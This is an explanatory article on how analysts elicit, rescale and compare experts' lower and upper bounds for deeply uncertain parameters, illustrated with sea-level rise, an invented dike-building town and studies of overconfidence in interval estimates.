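# Expert judgement and consensus on the bounds of deeply uncertain parameters in decision models

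## Deep uncertainty and the role of parameter bounds

Analysts who advise on floods, climate policy, health care or artificial intelligence often need numbers that nobody can yet measure or predict well, such as how far the sea will rise by 2100 or how much a research programme will cut the price of solar power. They commonly ask specialists for the lowest and highest plausible values, but the answers frequently differ. A plan that looks safe across one expert's range can fail for some values in another's, so how analysts obtain and combine these ranges can determine which plans a government or town considers good enough.

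The number goes into a decision model, a calculation that turns a choice and a set of parameter values into outcomes that matter to the decision maker. The model may be a single spreadsheet or a simulation of a whole economy. For a town that wants to build a dike, a very simple one would be

*L*(*h*, *s*) = *C*(*h*) + *D*(*h*, *s*)

where *h* is the height of the dike, *s* is the rise in sea level, *C* is the cost of building, *D* is the flood damage the town still suffers, and *L* is the total loss. The town picks *h*. Nobody picks *s*, and the model yields no answer until somebody supplies a value for it.

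Modellers can give some parameters a single value, but others only a range. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a model of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that Robalino and Lempert published in 2000. The modellers could enter 280 parts per million for the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation. But they could defend only a range, from 0 to 0.1, for the elasticity of economic growth with respect to the cost of energy (roughly, how strongly growth responds when energy prices rise). A parameter's bounds are the lowest and highest values that an expert, a group or an analyst includes in the analysis, and the interval between them is the plausible range.

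If everyone accepts a probability distribution over a parameter's range, the rest is mostly computation. The analyst draws many values from the distribution, runs the model on each, and obtains a distribution of outcomes. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes this procedure for models that link the climate to the economy. The problem is harder when people do not agree on a distribution.

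### When uncertainty counts as deep

Decision theorists have long sorted problems by how much the decision maker knows. In the best-known scheme, which Luce and Raiffa proposed in 1957, a decision is under risk when every possible outcome has a known probability, and under uncertainty when the probabilities are completely unknown or not meaningful. Many problems fit neither category, and operations researchers and engineers now describe many of them as deeply uncertain. According to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction from the American research institute RAND, uncertainty is deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that describes the system, the probability distributions for its key variables and parameters, or the value of the possible outcomes.

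Parameter bounds belong to the second item on that list, but in practice the items overlap, because a disagreement about the right model can lead to a disagreement about a parameter's value. For example, much of the uncertainty about sea level rise this century comes from the Antarctic ice sheet, particularly the grounding line, where ice resting on the sea bed begins to float. *Framework for High-End Estimates of Sea Level Rise for Stakeholder Applications* (Stammer, van de Wal and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which a cautious treatment of the grounding line's retreat gives an Antarctic contribution of 0.1 metres by 2100, while a more aggressive treatment gives 0.39 metres under the same high-emissions scenario.

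Future emissions add further uncertainty. Producing one overall distribution for sea-level rise requires assigning a probability to each emissions scenario. Stammer and colleagues report that climate scientists have largely rejected doing this because the result would depend so heavily on those probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, therefore gives a separate range for each scenario. For medium emissions, it judged a rise of 44 to 76 cm by 2100 "likely". It did not rule out a larger rise because of "deep uncertainty linked to ice sheet processes", as quoted in Carbon Brief's *The challenges in projecting future global sea levels* (2026).

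*Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, by Baker, Bosetti and Salo, uses a distinction between levels of uncertainty from Cox's *Confronting Deep Uncertainties in Risk Analysis* (2012). At Level 3, there are several plausible beliefs, typically because experts disagree. At Level 4, there is a complete lack of information about futures, models, outcomes and the weights people would put on them. Baker and colleagues' problem is at Level 3. Research teams at three institutions had separately asked experts how public research spending would change the future costs of clean energy technologies, and the pooled answers gave three alternative probability distributions for each of five technologies. Baker and colleagues write that with a single agreed distribution, this would have been ordinary decision making under uncertainty. The uncertainty was deep because there were three distributions, even though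 each was fully specified.

Asking experts for ranges makes sense mainly when the uncertainty comes from disagreement among them. An analyst can then list their beliefs and look for a plan that does well under every one. Such a plan has some merit whoever turns out to be right. When information is lacking altogether, there are no beliefs to list, and any bound the analyst writes down is close to a guess.

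The numbering of these levels differs between authors, so it is safer to describe the situation in words. *Deep Uncertainty*, by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, also has a Level 4, but defines it as the case in which people can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood, perhaps because the decision makers disagree about the ranking. A disagreement among experts that counts as Level 3 for Cox may well count as Level 4 for Walker and colleagues.

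The term "deep uncertainty" is used well beyond climate research, although the risk analyst Roger Cooke objects that some of this uncertainty only looks deep. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) applies the term to central banks, whose policymakers disagree about parameters such as the natural rate of interest and the slope of the Phillips curve, which links unemployment to inflation. Some policymakers accept the same model but disagree about which shocks have hit the economy, while others disagree about how the economy works.

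### Three things called a bound

An expert who says that the sea will rise by "at most 2 metres" can mean at least three things, and many misunderstandings in this field come from confusing them.

A parameter bound can state a physical limit. Pfeffer, Harper and O'Neel (2008), in *Kinematic constraints on glacier contributions to 21st-century sea-level rise*, worked out what glaciers would have to do to raise sea level by several metres this century, and concluded that a rise of more than 2 metres by 2100 was "physically untenable". Pfeffer explained in Mongabay's *Sea level rise likely limited to 2-6 feet by 2100* (2008) that for Greenland alone to add 2 metres, all the outlet glaciers involved would immediately have to start flowing more than three times faster than the fastest outlet glacier ever observed, and more than 70 times faster than they were flowing at the time.

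A claim like this has no probability attached, and it leaves open which values below the limit are likely. It is also only as reliable as the physics behind it. Klein and Pearson (2026), in *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100*, summarise a recent Royal Society journal paper and call a rise of over 2 metres within the century a real possibility. Their short summary does not answer the argument about glacier speeds, but it means that planners can no longer treat the 2008 figure as settled. One firmer limit is the rise from losing all the land ice on Earth, plus the expansion of warming water, but it is too high to be useful for designing a dike.

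The same words can also refer to the end of a credible interval, a range to which an expert attaches a stated probability. Horton and Grandey give 90% intervals for global sea-level rise by the end of this century of 0.3 to 1.0 metres if emissions are low and 0.5 to 1.9 metres if they are high. The upper ends of these intervals are not limits, because each interval explicitly leaves a 10% chance that the true value falls outside it, which means a 5% chance that it falls above if the two sides share that chance equally.

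The bounds of a range depend on the probability it is meant to cover as much as on the science. The IPCC uses "likely" for probabilities of about 66% or more. For a bell-shaped distribution, the ends of a 90% interval lie about 1.7 times as far from the centre as those of a 66% interval, so two experts with identical beliefs will report quite different bounds if one is asked for a "likely" range and the other for a 90% range.

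A bound may also be only the edge of the range an analyst has chosen to test. Planners studying the future of London's flood defences used a range of extreme sea levels labelled H++. Stammer and colleagues stress that the planners attached no probability to this range, and that scenarios of this type can exceed current estimates of the physical limits. One thought experiment about adaptation considered a sea-level rise of 5 to 6 metres by 2100, while a French regulation prescribes 60 cm.

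A bound of this kind reflects how much error the user can tolerate. Stammer and colleagues propose dividing sea-level rise above the IPCC's likely range into bands a few tens of centimetres wide, each with its own evidence and level of confidence, and letting users decide how far up to go. The operator of a coastal nuclear plant might plan for the highest band. A council that adds sand to its beach every ten or twenty years, and can revise its plan each time, might stay within the likely range. The two could choose different bounds even if they agreed on all the science.

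Stammer and colleagues warn that figures based on such different concepts cannot be compared quantitatively or combined. Pfeffer and colleagues' 2 metres was meant as the upper limit of possible sea-level rise, whereas Horton and Grandey's 1.9 metres is a level that the sea might exceed with a probability of perhaps 5%. The similarity of the two figures therefore does not show that the two groups agree, and their average would be meaningless.

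### A town, a dike and three experts

In this example, a seaside town must choose the height of a new dike. The uncertain parameter is how much the sea level will rise between now and 2100. The town asks three experts, and each gives a 90% credible interval for the rise. The town and all the numbers are invented.

| Expert | Lower bound (m) | Upper bound (m) | Width (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
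| B | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

They are roughly in line with published projections, though. A's interval is close to Horton and Grandey's for low emissions, and C's extends somewhat beyond theirs for high emissions. Published projections mostly concern the global average, while a dike has to withstand the sea in one place, where the rise can differ from the average by 20% or more, even before counting sinking land. (Jakarta is sinking by 10 cm a year, according to Carbon Brief.) For simplicity, the example assumes that the experts have already allowed for local differences and sinking land.

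A town council might ask for one best guess and build to it. The midpoints of the three intervals are 0.60, 0.95 and 1.30 metres, which average 0.95. A midpoint need not be an expert's best guess, but suppose the council orders a dike designed for exactly 0.95 metres. If A is right, the town has almost certainly paid for a higher dike than it needed. If C is right, the sea could exceed the design by more than a metre. Pfeffer made the same point about real coasts, where communities that plan for six feet and get two, or the reverse, could spend billions "solving the wrong problems".

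A best guess also misleads about the risk of flooding. If the rise is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.5 metres, the average is again 0.95, and a model run at that average shows a dry town. Run at each value separately, the same model shows a flooded town at 1.5 metres. The average of *D*(*h*, *s*) over the possible values of *s* generally differs from *D* at the average *s*, and the gap can be large because flooding does not grow in proportion to sea-level rise. Stammer and colleagues cite an estimate that half a metre of rise, together with local effects, can make a given extreme water level at least 100 times more frequent.

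So the town needs the upper part of the range, which a good central estimate does not supply. Two projections with similar central estimates can have quite different upper ends. *Modeling the Sea-Level Change from U.S. Vehicle Emissions* (2026) gives a central estimate of 91.3 cm for the global rise by 2100 since pre-industrial times, only 3 cm from that of the US Environmental Protection Agency, but the upper ends, 179.4 and 157.9 cm, are more than 20 cm apart. Cautious planners most need the tails, which are also the least understood part of the range. *A high-end estimate of sea level rise for practitioners* points out that existing models define them poorly.

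Once the council gives up on a single figure, it has to judge each dike over a set of possible rises. A decision's robustness is how well it performs across that set, and analysts have several competing formulas for it. The council must also set an acceptability threshold, which is the level of performance that counts as good enough. It might demand, for instance, that the sea top the dike no more than once a century on average. Mogensen and Thorstad combine the two ideas by calling an option satisfactory if it performs well enough in one particular situation, and robustly satisfactory if it does so across a suitably wide range of situations. Analysts using Robust Decision Making, a method from RAND, look for robustly satisfactory options by running a model over very many futures.

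Suppose that one of the available dikes meets the once-a-century threshold for any rise up to 1.2 metres. It meets the threshold throughout A's range, but misses it in the top 20 cm of B's range and in the top metre of C's, which is more than half of C's range. These results differ only because the ranges differ.

Even the phrase "more than half of the range" is questionable, because it gives every centimetre equal weight, as if a rise of 2.1 metres were as likely as one of 0.9 metres, and C never said that. Mogensen and Thorstad raise the general worry that a measure of robustness may amount to a probability measure of the kind that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. They think the worry may be answerable, but it at least gives the town a reason to ask what "suitably wide" means before counting.

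Each expert states a range, and the town combines the ranges by formula or discussion. The model turns the combined range into a range of losses for each dike height, which the council compares with its threshold to accept or reject the dike. A choice made early in this process affects all the later steps. If the council had not consulted C, the widest range would have ended at 1.4 metres, and the dike that copes with 1.2 metres would have seemed to fall only slightly short.

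## Eliciting a plausible range from one expert

When an expert gives a low and a high value for sea-level rise, the two will probably be too close together. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that when people give ranges they call 90% certain, the true value typically lies inside only about half the time. If sea-level experts did no better, and their misses fell equally on both sides, the sea would have a 25% chance of rising above the top of the range, instead of the 5% implied by a 90% range.

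Much of the advice on questioning experts aims to improve calibration, the match between the probabilities experts state and how often their ranges contain the true values. Analysts have collected this advice into structured elicitation protocols, which are documented procedures for obtaining numerical judgements while limiting known biases. Each expert normally answers alone first, and then some protocols bring the experts together while others average their answers.

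### Preparing the question

O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a one-day workshop in July 2014 where five experts estimated how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over in the UK would have in 2035. O'Hagan ran it using the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a widely used protocol. Training, a practice run and a review of the evidence took up the whole morning, so the experts did not start on the first real question until 14:15.

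The analyst first has to choose which quantity to ask about. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2022), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, advise asking about simple quantities that an expert could in principle observe, such as the proportion of patients who recover, and not asking directly for odds ratios, variances or regression coefficients. The elasticity of growth in Robalino and Lempert's climate model would fail this test because nobody can observe an elasticity. An analyst could instead ask how much smaller the economy would be ten years after a lasting doubling of energy prices, and work out the elasticity from the answer. Bojke and colleagues concede that they have no empirical evidence for their advice, which they base on their view that questions should match the way experts express their knowledge.

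The definition must be precise enough that two people could not read it differently. For the dike, "sea-level rise by 2100" needs a place, a starting date, an emissions scenario and a rule on whether sinking land counts. The definition should also make clear that the range expresses uncertainty about one number. A doctor asked for a range for the average recovery time may instead give the times of the quickest and slowest patients. That range describes how much patients vary and can be far wider than the doctor's uncertainty about the average. Bojke and colleagues warn against this confusion.

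SHELF organisers gather the evidence into a dossier, which the experts read in advance and can add to. O'Hagan recommends this because people rely on whatever comes easily to mind, often recent findings or their own. Others worry that background figures will themselves bias the answers towards those figures. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 participants to predict 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as turtle strandings and water temperatures. The researchers included past data only where it was public and they thought a question would be unclear without it.

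Experts also need practice with the questions. In an early attempt by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to elicit distributions remotely, experts received detailed instructions by email. O'Hagan reports that their answers showed they had either not read the instructions or not fully understood them.

### Bounds, centre, reasons and a check

A SHELF facilitator first asks the expert for a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U* such that the expert would be very surprised if the true value lay outside them. The facilitator then challenges the bounds, for example by asking the expert to imagine somebody claiming to have established that the true value is just above *U*. The expert should raise *U* if they would find the claim believable, and can leave it alone if they would suspect a mistake.

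The analyst next asks about the centre of the range. In SHELF, the expert gives the median, the value that the truth is equally likely to lie above or below, and usually the quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. In other procedures, the expert gives the most likely value or a "best guess". In a lopsided distribution the most likely value differs from the median, so the analyst should say which one they want.

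The expert should also give reasons. Without them, the council could not tell whether an upper bound of 1.4 metres came from someone who had considered the collapse of part of the Antarctic ice sheet and thought it very unlikely this century, or from someone who had not considered it.

The simplest check is that the best guess *B* lies between *L* and *U*. In two online experiments reported in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020), about a quarter of the sets of answers were incomplete or out of order. In a third experiment, with reminders on the screen and the task moved to the start of the survey, the share fell to 11%. Software can prevent some of these mistakes. In *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival*, a study of a treatment for childhood leukaemia, experts chose values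 on a sliding bar that blocked illogical survival figures, and the interviewers challenged each value before the expert confirmed it.

Showing the expert a graph of the distribution that their answers imply is a more demanding check, provided that the expert can make changes in response. In *Pain score distribution*, a study of elbow surgery, the researchers showed each expert the fitted curve, but the experts could not change it until later.

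### Why the bounds usually come first

A task force of ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research, compared five elicitation protocols used in health care. It reported that all five advise asking for the upper and lower bounds first (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024, *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*).

The main reason is anchoring, the tendency for a number already in mind to pull the next judgement towards it. O'Hagan demonstrated this on ten training courses with about 180 participants in total. He asked them for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. Those who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both questions.

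An expert who starts with a best guess of 0.8 metres may likewise move too little from it in either direction and give too narrow a range. If the expert starts with the bounds instead, each bound acts as an anchor, and O'Hagan expects their effects on the median to roughly cancel. Supporters of this order also hope that thinking about extremes first will bring more evidence to mind and so improve the best guess.

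Despite these sensible arguments, the order made little difference when Mandel and colleagues tested it. They ran three experiments, with 550 adults from Canada and the United States in the final analysis, and randomly assigned people to give their best guess either before or after the bounds. All the questions had percentage answers. Some were general knowledge, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Others had answers that nobody could look up, such as the share of survey respondents who had petted a cat in the last three days. They found that the order had no significant effect on the width of the ranges, on people's confidence in them, or on how often the ranges contained the true answer.

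Asking for the best guess last may have improved it a little. The average error was about 20 percentage points, compared with about 22 when the best guess came first. Only one of nine separate tests was statistically significant, but all nine differences were in the same direction, and the pooled effect was small and positive.

Earlier results are mixed. Mandel and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Block and Harper in which giving a best guess first improved calibration, and a 2004 experiment by Soll and Klayman in which the order did not affect it. Asking for the bounds first might still help specialists working in their own field, since Mandel and colleagues' participants were members of the public with no reward for accuracy. An analyst who needs the bounds anyway loses nothing by asking for them first, but doing so may not widen them.

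### Three formats for the bounds

The formats in common use differ mainly in who attaches a probability to the range, and when.

| Format | What the expert supplies | Probability that the range holds the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantiles, as at EFSA | Values at the 1st and 99th percentiles | 98%, set by the analyst beforehand |
| SHELF plausible range | Values beyond which the truth would be very surprising | None stated |
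| Four-step question | Lowest and highest realistic values | Stated by the expert afterwards |

Bragard, Dehnen‐Schmutz and colleagues (2019), in *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, used fixed quantiles for EFSA's assessment of *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that attacks olive trees and other crops. They asked for the 1st and 99th percentiles, then the median, then the quartiles. The 99th percentile is the value that the true value has a 1% chance of exceeding. Fixed quantiles have the clearest meaning in principle, and they let an analyst compare experts directly.

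People seem unable to adjust their bounds to a given small probability. O'Hagan asked participants on a course to imagine driving a taxi passenger to Heathrow Airport on a Friday evening, a trip that should take 33 minutes in usual traffic. He first asked some for a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others for a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. This was one small sample, but if the result is general, an expert might give much the same bounds for a 90% range as for a 98% range, even though the 98% range of a bell-shaped distribution should be about 1.4 times as wide.

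SHELF avoids the difficulty by attaching no probability to *L* and *U*. O'Hagan writes that it doesn't matter whether the expert has 95%, 99% or near certainty in mind, because the bounds are meant to make the expert consider the full range of possibilities. The analyst then fits a curve to the median and quartiles and normally ignores the bounds.

This is a problem for anyone who wants bounds, because the quartiles provide little information about the tails. Suppose an expert gives a median rise of 0.80 metres and quartiles of 0.64 and 1.00. A lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail, fits these answers exactly, and a normal curve fits them to within 2 cm. Yet the 99th percentile is about 1.7 metres on the lognormal curve and 1.4 on the normal one. The choice of curve, which the expert may never have discussed, has moved the upper bound by 30 cm. Some users instead assign a probability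 to the plausible range. The leukaemia study, which otherwise followed SHELF, treated the plausible limits as a 99% interval.

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) introduced the four-step question in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. The expert gives the lowest and highest realistic values and a best guess, then says how likely the range is to contain the true value. The IDEA protocol, which Hemming and colleagues used in their reef study, adopts this format.

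Asking for the probability last makes sense if people are better at judging a given range than at producing one for a set probability, and some evidence suggests they are. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) had participants produce ranges at a set confidence level, such as 90%, for quantities like the population of Spain. When asked how often such ranges would contain the true value, the same participants gave much lower figures, such as 50%, according to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*. In two experiments reported in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004), overconfidence almost disappeared when participants judged the probability of given ranges.

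The procedure in *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments* adds a first step, in which the expert gives absolute limits that they are 100% certain contain the number. The expert then gives the realistic bounds, a confidence level and a best estimate. This takes longer, but it separates physical limits from credible intervals.

### Rescaling four-step answers

Because each expert chooses a confidence level, four-step ranges are not directly comparable. One expert may be 60% sure of a range and another 85% sure. Analysts therefore convert the answers to a common level, using a formula that Mandel and colleagues take from Hemming and colleagues:

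new lower bound = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

new upper bound = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Here *C* is the expert's stated confidence and *S* is the level the analyst wants. Suppose an expert gives a lowest rise of 0.4 metres, a highest of 1.4 and a best guess of 0.8, with 60% confidence, and the town wants a 90% range. The ratio *S*/*C* is 90/60, or 1.5, so each bound moves to 1.5 times its original distance from the best guess. The lower bound moves from 0.4 metres below the best guess to 0.6 below, which gives 0.2 metres. The upper bound moves from 0.6 above to 0.9 above, which gives 1.7 metres. A dike that can withstand a rise of 1.2 metres is 20 cm short of the expert's original upper bound and 50 cm short of the adjusted one.

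The calculation is exact only if probability is spread evenly on each side of the best guess, all the way out to the new bounds. Most people give less probability to values further from their best guess. With a bell-shaped belief, a 90% range is nearly twice as wide as a 60% range, so widening the 60% range by half is not enough. If the expert's belief has that shape, with a wider spread above the best guess than below, the correct 90% bounds are about 0.02 and 1.97 metres. The formula's range of 0.2 to 1.7 metres would have only about a 79% chance of containing the true value, and its upper bound would be 27 cm too low. When an analyst shrinks a range to a lower confidence level, the formula leaves it too wide.

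The formula fails when *S* is close to 100%. Setting *S* to 100% in the same example gives bounds of about 0.13 and 1.8 metres. That would mean a rise above the upper bound is impossible, which the expert never claimed.

Rescaling can also push a bound past a physical limit. If an expert is 50% sure that between 1% and 20% of reefs will bleach, with a best guess of 5%, the rescaled 90% range runs from −2.2% to 32%. An analyst can replace the negative figure with zero, but this doesn't show whether 32% is a sensible upper bound. Stretching ratios instead of differences keeps everything above zero and gives a range from about 0.3% to 61%. The two upper bounds differ by a factor of nearly two, and the expert's four answers give no reason to prefer either. Asking the expert for the 90% range directly is safer than either calculation.

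All this assumes that the expert's stated confidence is accurate. If the expert is 60% sure of a range that deserves 40%, the rescaled range will be too narrow even if the shape of the belief is exactly right. A correspondent quoted in the blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) thinks overconfidence is a psychological problem that no mathematical method will fix consistently, but that some psychological manipulations might help a lot.

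### How often the ranges hold the truth

Soll and Klayman compared two ways of eliciting an 80% range. In one, people answered a single question about the range. In the other, they gave separate answers for a value that the truth had a 90% chance of exceeding and a value that it had a 90% chance of staying below. The two methods are logically equivalent, since each leaves 10% on either side. An essay co-written by Mandelkern gives figures for a comparison of this kind, in which 39% of the ranges from the single question contained the truth, compared with 57% of those from separate questions.

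The 18-point gain that Soll and Klayman found closes less than half of the gap to 80%. Hu and Simmons (2023) call it slight, but it seems more than that for a change that adds one question. Soll and Klayman's explanation is that people search their memory twice when they consider each end separately, and so find more varied evidence. Teigen and Jørgensen found something similar when they asked one group only for lower bounds and another only for upper bounds. Together, the answers made a wider range than people gave when asked for both at once.

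Speirs-Bridge and colleagues asked epidemiologists and public health experts to predict rates of infectious disease in two studies, with 21 and 24 participants. In another study, they asked 34 ecologists and biologists to predict populations of marine invertebrates. The experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time on average, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3).

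| Study | Format | Intended hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues, on typical results | 90% range | 90% | About 50% |
| Mandelkern | 80% range from one question | 80% | 39% |
| Mandelkern | 80% range from two questions | 80% | 57% |
| Speirs-Bridge and colleagues | Four-step question | 80% | 68% |
| Mandel and colleagues | Four-step question, rescaled | 80% | 62% to 67% |

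These figures do not establish that the four-step question removes most of the overconfidence. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues describe their result as a substantial decrease compared with previous studies, but those studies put different questions to different people. They also compared the four-step question directly with a three-point version, in which the analyst sets the confidence level. The four-step question did better by 0.61 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so its true advantage could be very large or close to nothing.

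Participants in Mandel and colleagues' study were still clearly overconfident with the four-step question. Their average stated confidence was already between 71% and 77%, so rescaling to 80% widened their ranges only modestly, and most of the overconfidence must have been in the ranges they originally gave. This is a little surprising, because Budescu and Du (2007) found that investors' 70% ranges were well calibrated, while their 90% ranges were too narrow and their 50% ranges too wide.

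Some of the overconfidence reported in the literature may come from how researchers choose questions. O'Hagan points out that experimenters who pick facts from an almanac may favour interesting ones with surprising values, which a reasonable person would miss more often. Mandelkern notes in an essay that people overestimate their accuracy mainly on hard tests. These objections matter for the lowest hit rates, but they have less force against the study by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, in which experts made predictions in their own fields and still fell about 12 points short.

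Expertise alone does not seem to prevent overconfidence. McKenzie and colleagues asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the industry and the university, so that each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The middles of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, which by itself should have made the ranges contain the true value more often, so the experts' ranges must also have been narrower. Narrower ranges that miss the true value about as often are little help to a town that needs a reliable upper bound.

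Another way to widen ranges is to derive them from probabilities instead of asking for them directly. Haran divided all the possible values into intervals and had people assign a probability to each, totalling 100%. Ranges derived from these answers contained the true value significantly more often than 90% ranges or ranges between the 5th and 95th percentiles that were asked for directly. SHELF offers a similar "roulette" method, in which the expert places counters in bins, but its guidance recommends quartiles or tertiles over this method.

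One objection is that people tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever bins they see. O'Hagan asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. They gave an average probability of 7.7% to a single bin for fewer than 60 medals. When O'Hagan split that bin in two, the total rose to 10.4%. The sample was small, but this tendency would move probability towards the extremes, and might account for part of Haran's improvement. Whoever draws the bins would also have some influence over the bounds.

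### How far the evidence supports the guidance

Bojke and colleagues reviewed 16 sets of guidelines and searched separately for evidence on five topics, including how to select experts and how to reduce bias. They found adequate empirical support for almost none of the choices an analyst has to make. Where the guidelines agreed, the reviewers assumed that the agreed method was best practice. This is understandable, but guideline writers read one another, so they can agree by repeating the same untested idea.

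Bojke and colleagues also ran experiments in which participants learned about a medical treatment from simulated patients, so the researchers knew what a well-informed answer would look like. Asking for the probabilities of fixed intervals represented people's uncertainty about as well as asking for values at fixed probabilities. The researchers therefore let decision makers choose either method, provided they use it consistently, but somewhat prefer counters and bins.

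Two years later, Soares and colleagues reached a similar view for the ISPOR task force, writing that there is "little to no empirical evidence" for choosing between the methods on which the five protocols differ. The two papers share several authors, so their conclusions are not fully independent. But in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (2021), Hanea, Hemming and Nane, who have worked mostly on other protocols, also list the best question format as an open problem. They recommend always asking for bounds, but call the idea that this improves the best guess for a one-off event "insufficiently tested".

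Without such evidence, the task force bases its suggestions on practical circumstances. If a committee needs an answer quickly, it suggests the protocol that Bojke and colleagues developed for the UK's Medical Research Council, which does not require experts to meet. If experts have little statistical background and cannot be trained in time, it advises against methods that ask for values at set percentiles. That would count against EFSA's format in a rushed exercise, even if its meaning is clear on paper. These suggestions concern practicality and do not show which format gives the most reliable bounds.

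The evidence best supports a few modest steps: asking about each end of the range separately, having the expert judge the finished range, and treating a stated 90% confidence with suspicion. An analyst who rescales the range should also keep the expert's original answers, so that others can see how much the formula changed them.

Better evidence is hard to get because, as O'Hagan explains, a proper trial would need many genuine experts, randomly assigned to different protocols, and quantities whose true values later became known. Researchers can't check a forecast for 2100 in time to improve the next one. The reef study suggests using questions that can be checked sooner, since regular monitoring provided the answers to all 14 of its questions fairly soon. Researchers could put similar questions to experts in each of the three formats and count how often the true value fell within the bounds.

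## How and why experts' ranges differ

Careful questioning can improve each expert's range, but it will not make the ranges match. In the dike example, expert A gave a 90% interval of 0.3 to 0.9 metres, B gave 0.5 to 1.4 and C gave 0.4 to 2.2. The town should find out why the ranges differ before it combines them. If A assumed low emissions and C assumed high ones, they may not disagree. If they disagree about how ice sheets collapse, averaging their answers would hide that disagreement, which is what the council most needs to know about.

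### Location, width, overlap and refusal

The most obvious difference is in location, with C's range centred 0.7 metres higher than A's. Two experts who expect the same rise can also give ranges of very different widths, because one is less sure.

Ranges are compatible if they overlap. All three experts include every value from 0.5 to 0.9 metres, so all three ranges could contain the true value. If another expert had said 1.1 to 2.2 metres, that range or A's would have to be wrong. Overlap is not enough for a dike builder, though, because a dike designed for 0.9 metres copes with every value the three experts share but is 1.3 metres too low for the top of C's range.

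An expert may also decline to give a range. Suppose the town asks a fourth expert, D, who replies that no ice-sheet model is good enough to support an upper bound. If the analyst leaves D out, the panel looks more confident than it is. The analyst should at least report the refusal and the reason for it.

A simple measure separates disagreement between experts from the uncertainty within each one. If every expert counts equally,

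total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

where variance is the square of the standard deviation. Vansteenberghe (2024), in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, credits Zarnowitz and Lambros with separating the two parts in a study of economic forecasters in 1987. For the dike, assume that each expert has a bell-shaped belief centred on the midpoint. The standard deviations are then about 0.18, 0.27 and 0.55 metres. The average of the experts' own variances is 0.136 and the variance of their means is 0.082, so disagreement accounts for about 38% of the total.

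Experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them can change separately. According to *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026), inflation forecasters' own uncertainty made up nine-tenths of the total when inflation was at the central bank's target. When inflation was below the target, their central forecasts drifted apart but each forecaster stayed as confident as before, so the width of individual ranges did not show the change.

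The formula compares only the means, so two experts whose distributions have the same mean but very different widths count as agreeing completely. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) gives a more general version that compares the experts' whole distributions pair by pair and therefore counts a difference in width as disagreement too.

### Fifty-two experts and five tipping points

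Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, met all of these differences at once. A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change, such as slightly more warming, produces a disproportionately large change in part of the climate system. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts individually completed a computer questionnaire about such events. The main analysis covers five:

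- a drastic weakening of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which includes the currents that carry warm water north
- the melting of the Greenland ice sheet
- the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet
- the dieback of at least half of the Amazon rainforest
- a shift to more persistent El Niño conditions in the Pacific

The experts chose the events they knew about and considered three corridors of warming up to 2200: below 2°C, 2 to 4°C, and above 4°C, relative to 2000. They judged the chance of triggering each event, which meant starting it or making it inevitable, even if the ice would take far longer to melt.

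Kriegler and colleagues explain the experts' probability ranges as betting prices. An expert who answers 0.2 to 0.6 would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and would sell one only for 60 cents or more. An expert who answers 0 to 1 is expressing complete ignorance and would not bet at any useful price.

In the questionnaire, experts first said whether triggering or not triggering was more probable, then which verbal labels for probability they would rule out, and only then gave conservative lower and upper bounds. After seeing the compiled, anonymous answers, they could revise their own. Lam and Majszak note in *Climate tipping points and expert judgment* that nobody pushed the experts towards a consensus.

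Nine of the 52 experts gave no probabilities, which left 43. Counted by event, 17 of the 81 responses (21%) were refusals, for two different reasons. In ten, the expert thought it inappropriate to state a probability, for example because the model results were inconclusive. In the other seven, the expert did not think the event would lead to dangerous climate change, so the refusal does not show how likely they thought the event was.

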